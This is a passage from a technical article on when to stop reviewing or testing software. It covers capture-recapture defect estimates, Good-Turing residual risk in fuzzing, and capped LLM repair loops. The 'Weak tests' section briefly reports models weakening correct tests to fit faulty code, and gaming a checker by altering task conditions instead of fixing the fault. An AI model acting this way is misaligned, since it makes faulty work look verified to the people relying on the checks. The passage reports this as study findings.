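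The correction failed because the size of the error varied between documents. Suppose two documents contain 20 defects each, and the original estimates are 20 and 6. Multiplying by 2.1 changes them to 42 and about 13, so the accurate estimate becomes far too high and the other remains far too low. The correction also multiplies the variance of the estimates by the square of the correction factor. For the jackknife with two inspectors, the variance increased by an average factor of 3.7.

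With three inspectors, the median error across all documents was near zero, and more than half of the jackknife estimates were within 20% of the true number of defects. The estimates for individual documents were much worse than these combined results, in which overestimates for some documents cancelled out underestimates for others. A good average is little help to a team that needs an estimate for one particular program.

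Other researchers had more success by using past data to change how they grouped the defects. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam separated defects that many reviewers found from those that few found, so that the defects within each group would be more similar in how easy they were to find. They tested this on a text with spelling and grammar errors. Without grouping, the estimates were too low. Separating defects found by more than 40% of the reviewers from the rest improved the estimates, but separating only those found by a single reviewer made the estimates too high.

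Runeson and Wohlin (1998), in *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, then used experience from earlier inspections to set up the grouping for C code. The grouped estimates were significantly better than the ungrouped ones. In that experiment, however, the ungrouped estimates were too high because the inspectors had already found nearly all the defects. The method needs past inspections that resemble the next one, which a team that has just changed its model or prompt may not have.

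### Choosing whether to reinspect

A team deciding whether to stop does not always need an accurate estimate of the total number of defects. Suppose a document contains 30 defects, two inspectors find 20 between them, and the team requires a recall of at least 57%. The real recall is 67%, so the document should pass. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the recall at 83%, so the document still passes.

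El-Emam and Laitenberger used this example to argue that researchers should test decisions as well as estimates. They simulated 1,000 inspections by two independent inspectors in each of 48 conditions. Every document had 30 defects, and the conditions varied the number of difficult defects, their difficulty and the inspectors' ability. A document passed if its estimated recall reached 57%, or 70% in a stricter version. As in the Bosch Telecom study, they compared this rule with never reinspecting.

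They recommended Chapman's formula because it always gave an estimate and usually led to better decisions than never reinspecting. At the 57% threshold, it did better in 39 of the 48 conditions, equally well in one and worse in eight. The jackknife was useless at this threshold because its estimated recall with two inspectors could not fall below about 67%, so it passed every document.

The recommendation is weaker than it sounds. El-Emam and Laitenberger acknowledge that the share of correct decisions was often below 70%. At the 57% threshold, Chapman's formula exceeded 70% in only eight conditions, and in all eight, never reinspecting did at least as well. Averaging their results over the 48 conditions gives 47% correct decisions for Chapman's formula and 24% for never reinspecting. Always reinspecting, which they did not test, would have been correct in the other 76% of cases, because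 so many conditions had weak inspectors or difficult defects. It would also have required the most reinspections.

Chapman's formula did worst with two able inspectors and many hard defects. In one condition, each inspector had a 72% chance of finding each of 10 easy defects and an 8% chance of finding each of 20 hard ones. Together they found about 41% of the defects, so the team should usually have reinspected. But both inspectors found so many of the same easy defects that the median estimate of the total was 53% too low, and the formula led to the right decision only 1.9% of the time.

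The simulation and the NASA study are compatible because an estimate can be far from the true total and still fall on the correct side of a threshold. However, the simulation does not show that two reviewers are enough for a reliable decision.

It is less certain how many reviewers are enough. As a rule of thumb, biologists recommend at least five catches, and preferably seven or ten. Briand and colleagues mention a 1998 study by Miller in which some models worked reasonably well with three inspectors. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* favours a different family, sample coverage estimators, which needed the fewest inspectors in that study to give accurate results. These first estimate how much of the total chance of detection, across all defects, belongs to the defects already found. Briand and colleagues suggest that, where quality control is very important, a team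 could get a better estimate by dividing the same effort among more inspectors.

### Shared blind spots

The estimate also goes wrong when reviewers tend to miss the same defects. Suppose A and B again find 12 and 10 defects, but now both find the same 8. The estimate falls to 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14 different defects, so only one seems to remain, but if the code contains 20, there are six left.

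Independent reviewers would share exactly 8 defects in only 7.5% of cases (see the table above), but reviewers with similar strengths and weaknesses might do so regularly. In this example, A found 60% of all the defects but 80% of those B found. The formula uses 80% as A's detection rate for all defects, so its estimate is 60/80, or three quarters, of the true total. If two reviewers produce identical lists of 12 defects, the formula gives a total of 12, however many defects the code contains.

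Defects that neither reviewer can find do not affect the estimate. If the code contained ten more defects of a kind that A and B never recognize, their lists and the estimate would stay the same. This also applies to the jackknife and the detection profile method, because both rely on counts of how many reviewers found each defect. The sixteen Pillow vulnerabilities that never reached the model are an example of such defects.

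### Reruns of one AI model

Repeated runs of one AI model violate the Lincoln-Petersen estimate's assumption that reviewers are independent. The runs differ mainly in the random choices the model makes as it generates text. Those choices may be independent, but a defect that is easy for the model to find in one run is usually easy to find in the next. A second run is therefore more likely to find a defect that the first run found than to find an average defect, which makes the overlap too large.

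In the findings that Wu and colleagues collected from ten runs, for example, the overlap between a typical pair implies a total of roughly 170 to 190 locations, but the ten runs together flagged 243. The findings were unconfirmed, so the comparison shows only that the formula underestimated how many different findings the model would produce.

Mh suits AI reruns better than human teams in one respect, because it assumes that reviewers are equally able and that some defects are easier to find than others. Running a model five or ten times is also much easier than finding five or ten inspectors. The jackknife may therefore give a reasonable estimate of what further runs of the same model would find, but it cannot estimate how many defects the model is almost certain to miss. None of the evaluations described above used AI reviewers, so the minimum of four human inspectors does not show that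 four runs of a model are enough.

How a team sets up the runs can also distort the overlap. Cloudflare gives its reviewer the earlier findings, which helps avoid repeats but makes the overlap useless for estimating remaining defects. The overlap will be too small if the reviewer avoids known defects and too large if it confirms them. For an estimate, each run should start without the earlier findings and examine the same version of the code. Using different models may reduce shared blind spots, although different models can still miss the same defects.

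If the team has removed false findings and matched the rest correctly, the remaining errors from reruns mostly make the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a rough minimum. An estimate of 20 remaining defects is a good reason to continue. But two runs that miss the same defects can produce an estimate of one just as easily as nearly defect-free code can, so an estimate that low is a poor reason to stop.

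## Fuzz testing and the chance of finding something new

Fuzz testing, or fuzzing, runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and watches for failures such as crashes and memory errors. Google has used it on a large scale since 2016. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google's fuzzers ran on more than 25,000 machines and found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in open-source projects.

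A fuzzer can generate inputs forever, and even a year without crashes does not prove that the code has no defects. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe a possible rule, which is to stop when the fuzzer reaches fewer than, say, 10 new branches of the code in 15 minutes. But the team cannot tell from such a threshold how much risk it is accepting. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, wrote that the decision to stop was mostly a judgement call based on experience and guesswork.

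### Inputs as animals, defects as species

Marcel Böhme proposed treating fuzzing as the discovery of species. To estimate how many insect species live in a forest, an ecologist catches a sample, sorts it by species and extrapolates to the species not yet caught. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to a caught insect, and its species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a defect, a branch or a path through the code.

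Capture-recapture estimates how many defects remain. Böhme was more interested in the discovery probability, the chance that the next observation is of a new species. The Good-Turing estimate of this probability is:

s / n

Here n is the number of observations and s is the number of singletons. I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in the textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, introduces it through Turing's work on the Enigma cipher machine.

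Suppose a fuzzer has caused 20 crashes, which developers trace to six defects. Four of the defects caused 8, 5, 3 and 2 crashes, and the other two caused one each. Then s = 2 and n = 20, so the chance that the next crash comes from a new defect is about 10%. If the fuzzer needed 20,000 inputs to cause those crashes, the chance that the next input reveals a new defect is 2/20,000, or one in 10,000. Both figures are correct, but the first is per crash and the second is per input, so a team has to be clear about which it counts as an observation.

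The formula works because it counts the crashes that would have revealed a new defect if they had come last. Only two of the 20 crashes, the singletons, would have done so, because each of the other 18 shares its defect with at least one other crash.

A defect that causes each crash with probability p is a singleton after n crashes with probability n p (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p (1 − p)^(n−1), which is also the probability that the first n − 1 crashes miss the defect and the next one reveals it. On average, therefore, s/n equals the discovery probability after n − 1 crashes (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015, *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*). One more crash can only lower that probability, so s/n is, on average, a slight overestimate of the discovery probability after n crashes.

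### How many remain and how soon the next one appears

A discovery probability of 10% doesn't determine how many defects remain. There might be one unseen defect that causes 10% of crashes, or 1,000 that each cause 0.01%. In both cases, there is about a 12% chance that 20 crashes would reveal no unseen defects, so the record doesn't show which case applies. After 22 more crashes, there is a 90% chance that the single defect would have appeared, which would complete the search. With 1,000 rare defects, the same 22 crashes would reveal about two and leave about 998.

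If each pass is an observation, s/n estimates the number of new defects the next pass will find. For the earlier artifact with 20 easy and 100 hard defects, the expected number of singletons after five passes is about 9.35, which gives an estimate of 1.87. The sixth pass would find 1.81 on average, so the estimate is very accurate, although about 90 defects remain.

The total is harder to estimate because it depends on defects that may almost never appear. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues point out in *Reachable Coverage* that even deciding exactly which parts of a program a fuzzer can reach would amount to solving software verification.

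A low discovery probability means that further trials of the same kind are unlikely to find new defects soon. This can justify stopping, but the program may still have many defects.

### Residual risk in fuzzing

Residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a defect not yet found. If a campaign has found no defects, there are no singleton defects to count, and s/n is zero. Böhme solved this by counting code coverage as well. If defects and parts of the code both count as species, an input that triggers a new defect also discovers a new species. The chance of discovering any new species is therefore at least as high as the residual risk. A client might require this chance to be below one in 100 million, and the tester could then estimate how many more inputs that would take.

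Böhme tested the approach by running AFL, a popular fuzzer, on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as the campaigns went on. Böhme described the evaluation as preliminary, and later work found both overestimates and underestimates.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found that s/n can be far too high because one input usually covers many parts of the code at once. In their illustration, the first 99 inputs leave 4 singletons, and the 100th enters a long, unexplored branch and raises the number of singletons to 1,021. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is too large to be a probability. Here s/n estimates the expected number of new parts of the code that the next input will cover. To estimate the chance that it covers anything new, Lee and Böhme instead count the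 inputs that cover at least one singleton. Of the 100 inputs, 3 do, so the estimate is 3%.

They compared both estimates on eight programs, running 20 campaigns of 24 hours on each. To approximate the true discovery probability at any point, they ran the same number of inputs again and counted how many covered something new. For the database program SQLite, the probability fell to one in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The new estimate reached that threshold after about 7 minutes, but s/n took almost 6 hours. Across the programs and thresholds tested, the median delay was 17% of the necessary time with the new estimate and 127% with s/n. On Libpcap, either estimate would have led to stopping hours too late.

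Even the better estimate greatly overstates the risk of defects, because most new code a fuzzer reaches contains no new defect. On four programs with known bugs, its average error was between 38 and 348 times the actual residual risk. An upper bound that loose is safe, but a team that waits for it to fall below a strict threshold will do a lot of unnecessary testing.

### Campaigns that learn from their discoveries

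The formula assumes that the chance of each discovery stays the same throughout the campaign. This holds for a blackbox fuzzer, which doesn't track what its inputs do inside the program. AFL and most other popular fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which save any input that reaches new code and alter the saved inputs to make later ones. Suppose a program rejects every file that lacks a certain header. Random inputs almost never contain the header, but once one does, the fuzzer saves it and produces thousands of variations that get past the check. Defects in the code behind the check then become much easier to find.

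Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. A tester who stops when the estimate falls to the allowed risk might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that risk. Böhme's 2018 result, also from AFL, was much more favourable.

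The 2021 paper proposed two kinds of correction. The Reset estimator counts singletons only from the inputs generated since the fuzzer last saved one (or since an earlier save, depending on a setting). The Mean Local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer chooses each input. Lee and Böhme's later test only partly supports the claim by Böhme and colleagues that an engineer could use their estimators to stop a campaign with confidence. The Reset estimates were at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. The Mean Local estimates were typically about 70 times too high, and Lee and Böhme's modified version was still about 30 times too high. A team that must choose between them should prefer the overestimates, because they waste time but do not make a program look safer than it is.

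### The rising cost of each discovery

Böhme and Falk measured how much more fuzzing it takes to find one more defect. They ran the greybox fuzzers AFL and LibFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated doubling the number of machines by halving the time taken to reach each discovery, which assumes that machines can share work without any overhead.

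Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same defects. Finding more defects in the same time took far more machines, because each additional defect multiplied the number needed by a roughly constant factor. If a hundredfold increase in machines finds five more defects, another hundredfold increase will find about five more at most.

This pattern arises when some defects appear far more often than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 triggers the first defect, one in 2,000 the second, one in 4,000 the third, and so on. Testers can then expect to find about one more defect each time they double the number of inputs. The next defect always takes about as many additional inputs as all the previous ones together, so the campaign has no obvious end point.

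The effort needed to find something new did not rise smoothly on every program. For LibXML2, a library that reads XML files, coverage increased unexpectedly after a period of slower growth. When Böhme and Falk continued the campaigns for three months, they saw two phases, each with its own steady rate of discovery per doubling. A rule that stops campaigns when they are finding little could have ended them just before the second phase.

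The calculation applies to any reviewer whose chances of detecting the remaining defects vary widely. These experiments used fuzzers, so they do not show that every new defect doubles the amount of AI review needed.

### User reports at release

A developer may care more about the defects users will encounter than about those a fuzzer will find. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies s/n to reports from beta testers, who use a program before its general release. If each report is a random draw from users' encounters with defects, s/n estimates the chance that the next defect a user encounters will be one not seen in testing.

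They argue for this quantity because a count of defects ignores how many people each one affects. Ten defects in an obscure configuration menu may matter less than one on the sign-in screen. The reports already reflect frequency of use, so the developer does not need a separate model of how people use the program.

To justify the formula, they imagine an urn that contains every defect seen at least twice, plus a reservoir of infinitely many defects so rare that no two draws from it are the same. They assign every singleton to the reservoir. The observed reports are then most likely when the reservoir's share of the urn is s/n. But some singletons are ordinary defects that happened to appear only once, so treating them all as signs of unseen defects tends to make the estimate too high.

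A software defect can also hide others. A crash at sign-in, for example, prevents anyone from reaching a faulty payment page. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare such a defect to a closed door, and argue that the defects behind it cannot affect more users than reach the door. If testers have not found the blocking defect, the share of users it affects already includes everyone the hidden defects could affect.

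That argument works for the program in its current state, but developers normally fix known defects before release. Suppose 40% of testers report the sign-in crash. The crash is not a singleton, so it adds nothing to s. Once the developers fix it, those testers can reach the payment page, and all of them may meet the hidden defect there, even if the estimate before the fix was zero. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that each estimate applies to only one version, and that the team needs new reports after a fix that opens up new parts of the program.

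The reports must also record each encounter with a defect. Public bug trackers usually contain one report per defect however many people met it, which would make almost every defect a singleton and push s/n towards 1. Automatic crash reports are more suitable. Even then, s/n is a share of encounters rather than of users. If one user in ten meets a defect, nobody meets more than one, and 30% of the encounters are with new defects, about 3% of users meet a new defect.

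### An upper bound only on average

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the estimate on simulated reports, because the true probability is known only in a simulation. In the main test, 20 defects were equally common, so each made up 5% of encounters.

| Encounters | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
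| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

They describe s/n as a conservative upper bound, and the averages support this. But a developer has only one sample, and the estimate was too low in 47% of samples of 25 encounters. For example, a sample might miss 7 defects that together account for 35% of encounters. If it contains 7 singletons, the estimate is 7/25, or 28%.

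The 89% for samples of 100 is less reassuring than it looks, because in about 89% of those samples all 20 defects had already appeared. The true value was then zero, so no estimate could have been too low. In the rest, at least one defect was missing, and the true value was at least 5%. The estimate could reach 5% only with five or more singletons, but the average number was about 0.6. The estimate was therefore almost always too low when a defect remained to be found.

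Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest adding a margin for sampling error. A team can also get a bound that holds for individual samples by freezing its list of known defects and making a fixed number of new observations. If 25 independent observations reveal no new defects, the discovery probability is below about 11% with 95% confidence. With 300, it is below about 1%. The team must choose the number in advance, because otherwise it could keep going until it got a long enough run without a discovery by chance.

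### What no estimate can guarantee

A larger sample usually makes s/n more accurate in absolute terms, but the relative error may stay large. If the true probability is 0.01% and the estimate is 0.1%, the difference is 0.09 percentage points, but the estimate is ten times the true value.

Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can guarantee a relative error that shrinks towards zero for every population. They constructed pairs of populations that can produce the same sample, even though the unseen species are 1.4 times as common in one as in the other. Any method would give the same estimate for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the same result.

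A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about rare species. The Good-Turing estimate works if there are enough of them, roughly as in a power law, where the number of singletons keeps growing with the sample. Ayed shows that essentially no other method can improve faster in that case. The estimate fails if each species is half as common as the one before, like the defects in the doubling example. The average number of singletons then stays at about 1.4 however long the campaign runs, so a chance difference of one or two has a large effect on the estimate.

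This limits what can be guaranteed about s/n, but it does not mean that s/n is usually far off. Mossel and Ohannessian prove only a very small error with a very small probability, and they did not seriously try to find larger values. In practice, the adaptive bias in greybox fuzzing causes much more error.

### The next finding from an AI reviewer

For an AI reviewer, the simplest observation to count is one pass over unchanged code. Suppose the confirmed defects from five passes include three singletons, two from the first pass and one from the fourth. The expected number of new defects in a sixth pass is 3/5, or 0.6. Two of the five passes contained a singleton, so by Lee and Böhme's method the chance that the sixth finds anything new is about 40%. At Anthropic's $15 to $25 per review, each new defect would cost about $25 to $42, plus the time to check the findings. But five passes are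 very few observations, and one singleton more or less would change the expected number by a third.

The team must first remove false findings, since those that appear only once would raise s. As with overlap estimates, every pass must also use the same code and prompt and start without the earlier findings. Otherwise, singletons from earlier passes may not reliably predict whether the next pass will find something new.

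Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that how often fuzzing finds a defect depends on how the machine generates inputs, and is unrelated to how people use the program. Similarly, repeated passes by an AI reviewer measure how readily the model reports each defect, not how often users encounter it. A model might report an obscure configuration error in every pass and never report a fault that every user meets at sign-in. The estimated chance of finding something new would then fall to zero as the passes continued, with the sign-in fault still in the program.

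## Repair loops with tests and a fixed number of attempts

In a repair loop, a model writes code, a tool checks it, and the model uses any error messages to correct it. The loop ends when the code passes the check or the model runs out of attempts. Unlike the methods for inspections and fuzzing, this requires no estimate of how many defects remain. The team only has to choose the check and the maximum number of attempts. Several recent experiments have measured how much each extra attempt adds.

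### How the loop works

Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, describe the usual design:

1. The model receives the task and writes a first version.
2. A tool compiles the code, analyses it or runs tests on it.
3. If the code passes, the loop ends and returns it.
4. If the code fails, the model receives the errors and writes a repaired version, which goes back to step 2.
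5. If the code still fails after the last permitted repair, the loop ends with an error.

Each repair is a round of review in which a tool replaces the reviewer. A cap of three repairs allows four attempts, because the first version is also an attempt. Some researchers count repairs and others count attempts, so a limit of five may mean five repairs or four.

Without a cap, the loop could run forever, for example if fixing one fault keeps bringing back another. As a further safeguard, the system for repairing database queries in *Post-SQLFix* (2026) accepts a repair only if it reduces the number of rules the query violates. If a query starts with four violations and the system allows three tries at each stage, it can accept at most four repairs and call the model at most 12 times. The loop is therefore guaranteed to halt, but the query may still violate some rules when it does.

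### Ten repairs with three models

Developers of repair loops often cap the number of attempts at three or five without testing other values. Kiecker and colleagues ran six loops for up to ten repairs each and recorded the share of tasks completed after each repair. They used three low-cost models, Gemma-4, Qwen3.5 and gpt-4o-mini.

Four of the loops came from published tools. INTERVENOR and OpenCodeInterpreter write short programs, LDB translates code from one programming language to another, and CASCADE writes tests. A fifth loop, which also wrote tests, imitated a person pasting errors into a chat. The sixth was a second version of OpenCodeInterpreter that gives the model information about the tests only when its code fails, whereas the original includes the tests in the first prompt.

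The table gives the average increase in completed tasks at each repair, relative to the number completed before that repair. The last column compounds the increases from the sixth repair to the tenth.

| Loop | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repairs 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop | 266.7% | 92.2% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
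| CASCADE | 14.3% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 4.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests withheld at first | 871.4% | 11.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| LDB | 31.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The 871.4% reflects a very low starting point. A rise from 7% of tasks completed to 68%, for example, is 61 percentage points, or 871% of the starting value. A rise from 87% to 91% is an increase of only 4.6%, even though that loop ends with more tasks completed. Since no completion rate can exceed 100%, an average increase of 871% means that at least one of the three models started at about 10% or lower.

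That low start was largely due to the prompt. The model had to write code for tests it had not seen, and the first error messages gave it information that the original version supplies from the beginning. After the first few repairs, the two versions followed similar curves. A large gain from the first repair can therefore mean the first prompt left out information the model needed.

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs provide the vast majority of the achievable gain, and improvements fall to nearly zero shortly after the fifth to seventh. As a rough check, compounding the averages in the table shows that the loops had made between 81% and 98% of their ten-repair gain by the fourth repair. INTERVENOR had the lowest share, but its total gain was small, so the last six repairs increased its completed tasks by only about 2.5%. They increased the basic chat loop's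 completed tasks by about 12%, so they might be worth running there.

The shape of the curve depended more on the tool than on the model. With LDB, Qwen3.5 started near 30% and Gemma-4 near 85%, but both levelled off at about the same point. A team that changes its test feedback or prompts should therefore measure the curve again, even if it keeps its model. Kiecker and colleagues did not repeat every run and caution that stronger models may need fewer repairs.

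### The failures that remain

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) ran a similar experiment with seven models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model could make up to four repairs on two sets of short Python problems, 164 from the HumanEval benchmark and 257 from MBPP. The first repair gave every model its largest gain on both sets, and the first two together gave 76% to 95% of the total gain.

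Arimbur also counted the problems solved at each repair on HumanEval. Adding up the counts for all seven models gives the following totals.

| Repair | Failing solutions before it | Solutions it fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 229 | 78 | 34% |
| 2 | 151 | 21 | 14% |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 12% |
| 4 | 114 | 4 | 4% |

As in the simple yield curve, the number of failures fixed in each round would fall even if every repair were equally likely to succeed. But the share of remaining failures fixed also fell. If it had stayed at 34%, about 43 failures would have remained after four rounds of repair, but 110 did. This resembles the earlier example of easy and hard defects, where the easy ones ran out first.

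The type of error explains some of the difference. Models eventually repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the code refers to something undefined, but only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the code runs but gives a wrong answer. Unlike the message for a name error, the message for an assertion error doesn't identify the fault, so the model has to work out which part of its reasoning failed.

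Better instructions can help more than additional repair attempts. When Arimbur told Llama 3.3 70B to reason step by step about the cause of each error, it solved 96.3% of the HumanEval problems after two repairs. With the basic instructions, it solved 87.8% after two repairs in one run and 93.3% after four repairs in another. Some of this difference is due to chance, because the model's first-attempt score also varied between runs, from 81.1% to 84.1%.

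Gains from repair also level off for other kinds of code, though not always at the same point. In *Rule-Guided and Trajectory-Aware Repair for LLM-Based HLS Generation* (2026), on hardware design code, the first three of five repair rounds gave 70% to 83% of the improvement, and the fifth still added some. In *IaC-Guard-V* (2026), most successful fixes to cloud configuration files came in the first two attempts, and a third retry added an average of 2 percentage points.

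*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) suggests that repairs can stop working because the model lacks context about the code. Test failures could point the model to surface errors but could not supply that context. The task was to add error handling to existing code, with up to four repairs. A model solved 84% of tasks with the basic prompt and 96% with extra context about the code, counting a task as solved if any of five samples passed.

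Translation between systems for parallel programming is an exception to the early levelling-off. In *More with Less* (2026), three models translating from OpenMP to SYCL solved at most 12.5% of tasks on the first attempt. Their success rates then rose steadily to 58%, 75% and 79% within nine repairs. A cap of three would have stopped those loops while they were still improving.

### Another repair or a fresh attempt

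These curves show how much repair adds to a single attempt, but a model might also succeed if it started again. A model with a 40% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a 78% chance of solving it at least once in three. Showing that error messages help requires comparing repairs with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson et al., 2023) compared repair with drawing more independent samples, using an earlier generation of models. Repair was often no better. GPT-4 benefited substantially, but weaker models often failed to improve or got worse.

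Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found much the same with small Qwen2.5-Coder models, which had up to eight retries on each of 378 short problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 56.6% on its first attempt. Repairs based on test output raised this to 68.8%, but fresh attempts raised it to 74.9% and used about half as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces). At 7 billion parameters, the two methods were about equal, at 81.0% for repair and 82.0% for fresh attempts.

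Verma attributes the weaker repair results to anchoring, in which a model stays close to a failed program it can see. When shown its last attempt, a model wrote a nearly identical program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started again. Showing the model the test output had no measurable benefit over telling it only that the program was wrong. The disadvantage of repair shrank as first attempts improved, which makes sense if the problem is staying close to bad code. The disadvantage may therefore be small or absent in stronger models.

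Arimbur's results partly support this. Llama 3.1 8B solved slightly more HumanEval problems with five independent samples (79.9%) than with one attempt and four repairs (76.8%). Two stronger models did better with repair, by 2.4 and 3.6 points, and a third did equally well either way. However, the repairs used the model's most likely output each time, while the independent samples included randomness, so the error messages were not the only difference between the two methods.

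Arimbur also found that repair used fewer tokens than resampling, and less than half as many for Llama 3.3 70B. But the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the resampling figures appear to include all five samples for every problem. Resampling would have used far fewer tokens if it had also stopped at the first success. Verma let both methods stop early, and fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every model size.

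*Fix, Not Just Resample* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested repair in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof and reports why it rejects a step. The system proposed several candidates for each step and could repair each rejected candidate up to three times. The first repair provided 84% to 96% of the benefit of repair.

With five candidates per step, allowing one repair raised the share of theorems proved from 29.9% to 33.5% and the average time per theorem from 116 to 192 seconds. Eight candidates without repair proved 34.8% in 201 seconds, so extra candidates did slightly better than repair in roughly the same time. Eight candidates with one repair proved 38.7% in 367 seconds, but Deng and colleagues did not test whether even more candidates could match that in the same time.

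A loop can also combine the two methods. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, model the effectiveness of attempt t as:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

Here E₀ is the initial effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ attempts, which is about 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46) and about half an attempt for GPT-3.5 Turbo (λ = 1.33). They tested 18 models on HumanEval and concluded that most lose 60% to 80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. The curve fitted 14 models well or very well and three poorly. It could not be fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved essentially every problem within two attempts.

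Adnan and Kuhn then used the curve to decide when to clear the conversation and start again from the original problem. They tried two restart points with each of nine models, keeping the total at six attempts. Sixteen of the 18 combinations solved more problems than continuous repair, and the other two solved one fewer. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 72.6% to 82.3% of problems solved.

The improvement from starting again suggests that the model's own failed attempts were partly why later repairs failed, as in Verma's experiment. Starting again would not have helped if the remaining problems had simply been too hard. Still, several of the gains were only a problem or two, and Adnan and Kuhn chose the restart points using results from the same benchmark.

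For small models, a fresh attempt is therefore at least as good a default as another repair. For stronger models, the evidence tends to favour one or two repairs, but none of these comparisons fully isolates the value of feedback when both approaches have the same budget. Restarting after two failed repairs is a reasonable compromise and doesn't require a larger budget.

### Weak tests

A loop can also stop too early if the code passes tests too weak to expose its faults, a particular risk when the model writes the tests itself. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had three models write tests for a missing function, write the function, and then revise both for up to ten rounds. A model could end the loop whenever it judged the work complete. The final score came from the repository's original tests, which were withheld from the models.

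Most of the failed functions had passed the model's own tests but failed the hidden ones. If a model misunderstands what a function should do, it can write the same mistake into the code and the tests, so the code passes. More rounds of the same tests would not reveal the problem.

The models also differed in when they stopped. DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely stopped when its code first passed. It kept strengthening the tests and gained the most from further rounds. Qwen3-Coder sometimes stopped while its code was still failing its own tests, and it gained the least. Improvement levelled off after six or seven rounds for all three models, and raising the cap from five to ten rounds added only 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points.

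Letting the models revise their tests helped, because some of the first tests were wrong. When Yu and colleagues froze the tests after the first draft, the models improved less. A model that can revise its tests may weaken a correct one to fit faulty code, but this mistake and the opposite one, changing correct code to satisfy a faulty test, together accounted for less than 10% of failures.

Applying several checks to the same work shows how much the choice of check matters. In *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications*, Joo, Han and colleagues (2026) had eight models write specifications for simulations of air-conditioning systems, with up to three repairs. The checks tested whether the file was valid, whether the simulation could be built, whether it settled into a steady state, and whether its behaviour matched a hidden reference.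 For seven of the models, at least 98.6% of trials produced a simulation that could be built, but the share that matched the reference ranged from 50.0% to 98.6%. A loop that stopped once the simulation could be built would have accepted nearly all of this work, including the many simulations that behaved wrongly.

Detailed feedback can also help a model pass for the wrong reason. The error message from the last check gave the acceptable range for each measurement. A model could therefore get a temperature into range by changing an operating condition stated in the task instead of fixing the actual fault, a component of the wrong size. Joo and colleagues compared passing specifications with the original descriptions to look for such changes.

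### When more repairs lower the score

The curves from Kiecker and colleagues and from Arimbur cannot fall, because a task leaves the loop once it passes. Scores can fall when a loop keeps editing partly correct work. *RePro* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used models to write code reproducing the methods of 20 machine-learning papers. The system extracted an average of 164 criteria per paper, had a model judge whether the code met them, and revised the code accordingly.

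The average score rose from 52.8% before any revision to 62.6% after the fourth, then fell to 61.4% after the fifth. The first two revisions added 3.0 points each, the third 1.4 and the fourth 2.4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the fifth may have caused overfitting or added noise. But a fall of 1.2 points across 20 papers could also be due to chance, and the share of individual requirements met fell by only 0.2 points. The result is a reason to check whether scores fall with more revisions, but it is weak evidence that four revisions is the best number.

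*SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Ezra Gafniel and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Art of Repair* (2025) for a similar effect in program repair, where additional rounds sometimes reduced effectiveness. A simple precaution is to save every version and return the one with the best test result, which may not be the last. Joo and colleagues scored the best attempt for this reason, and separately recorded how often the final one was worse. Choosing a version this way is only as reliable as the tests, since a later version can pass more of them and still be worse in ways they do not measure.

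### Choosing a cap

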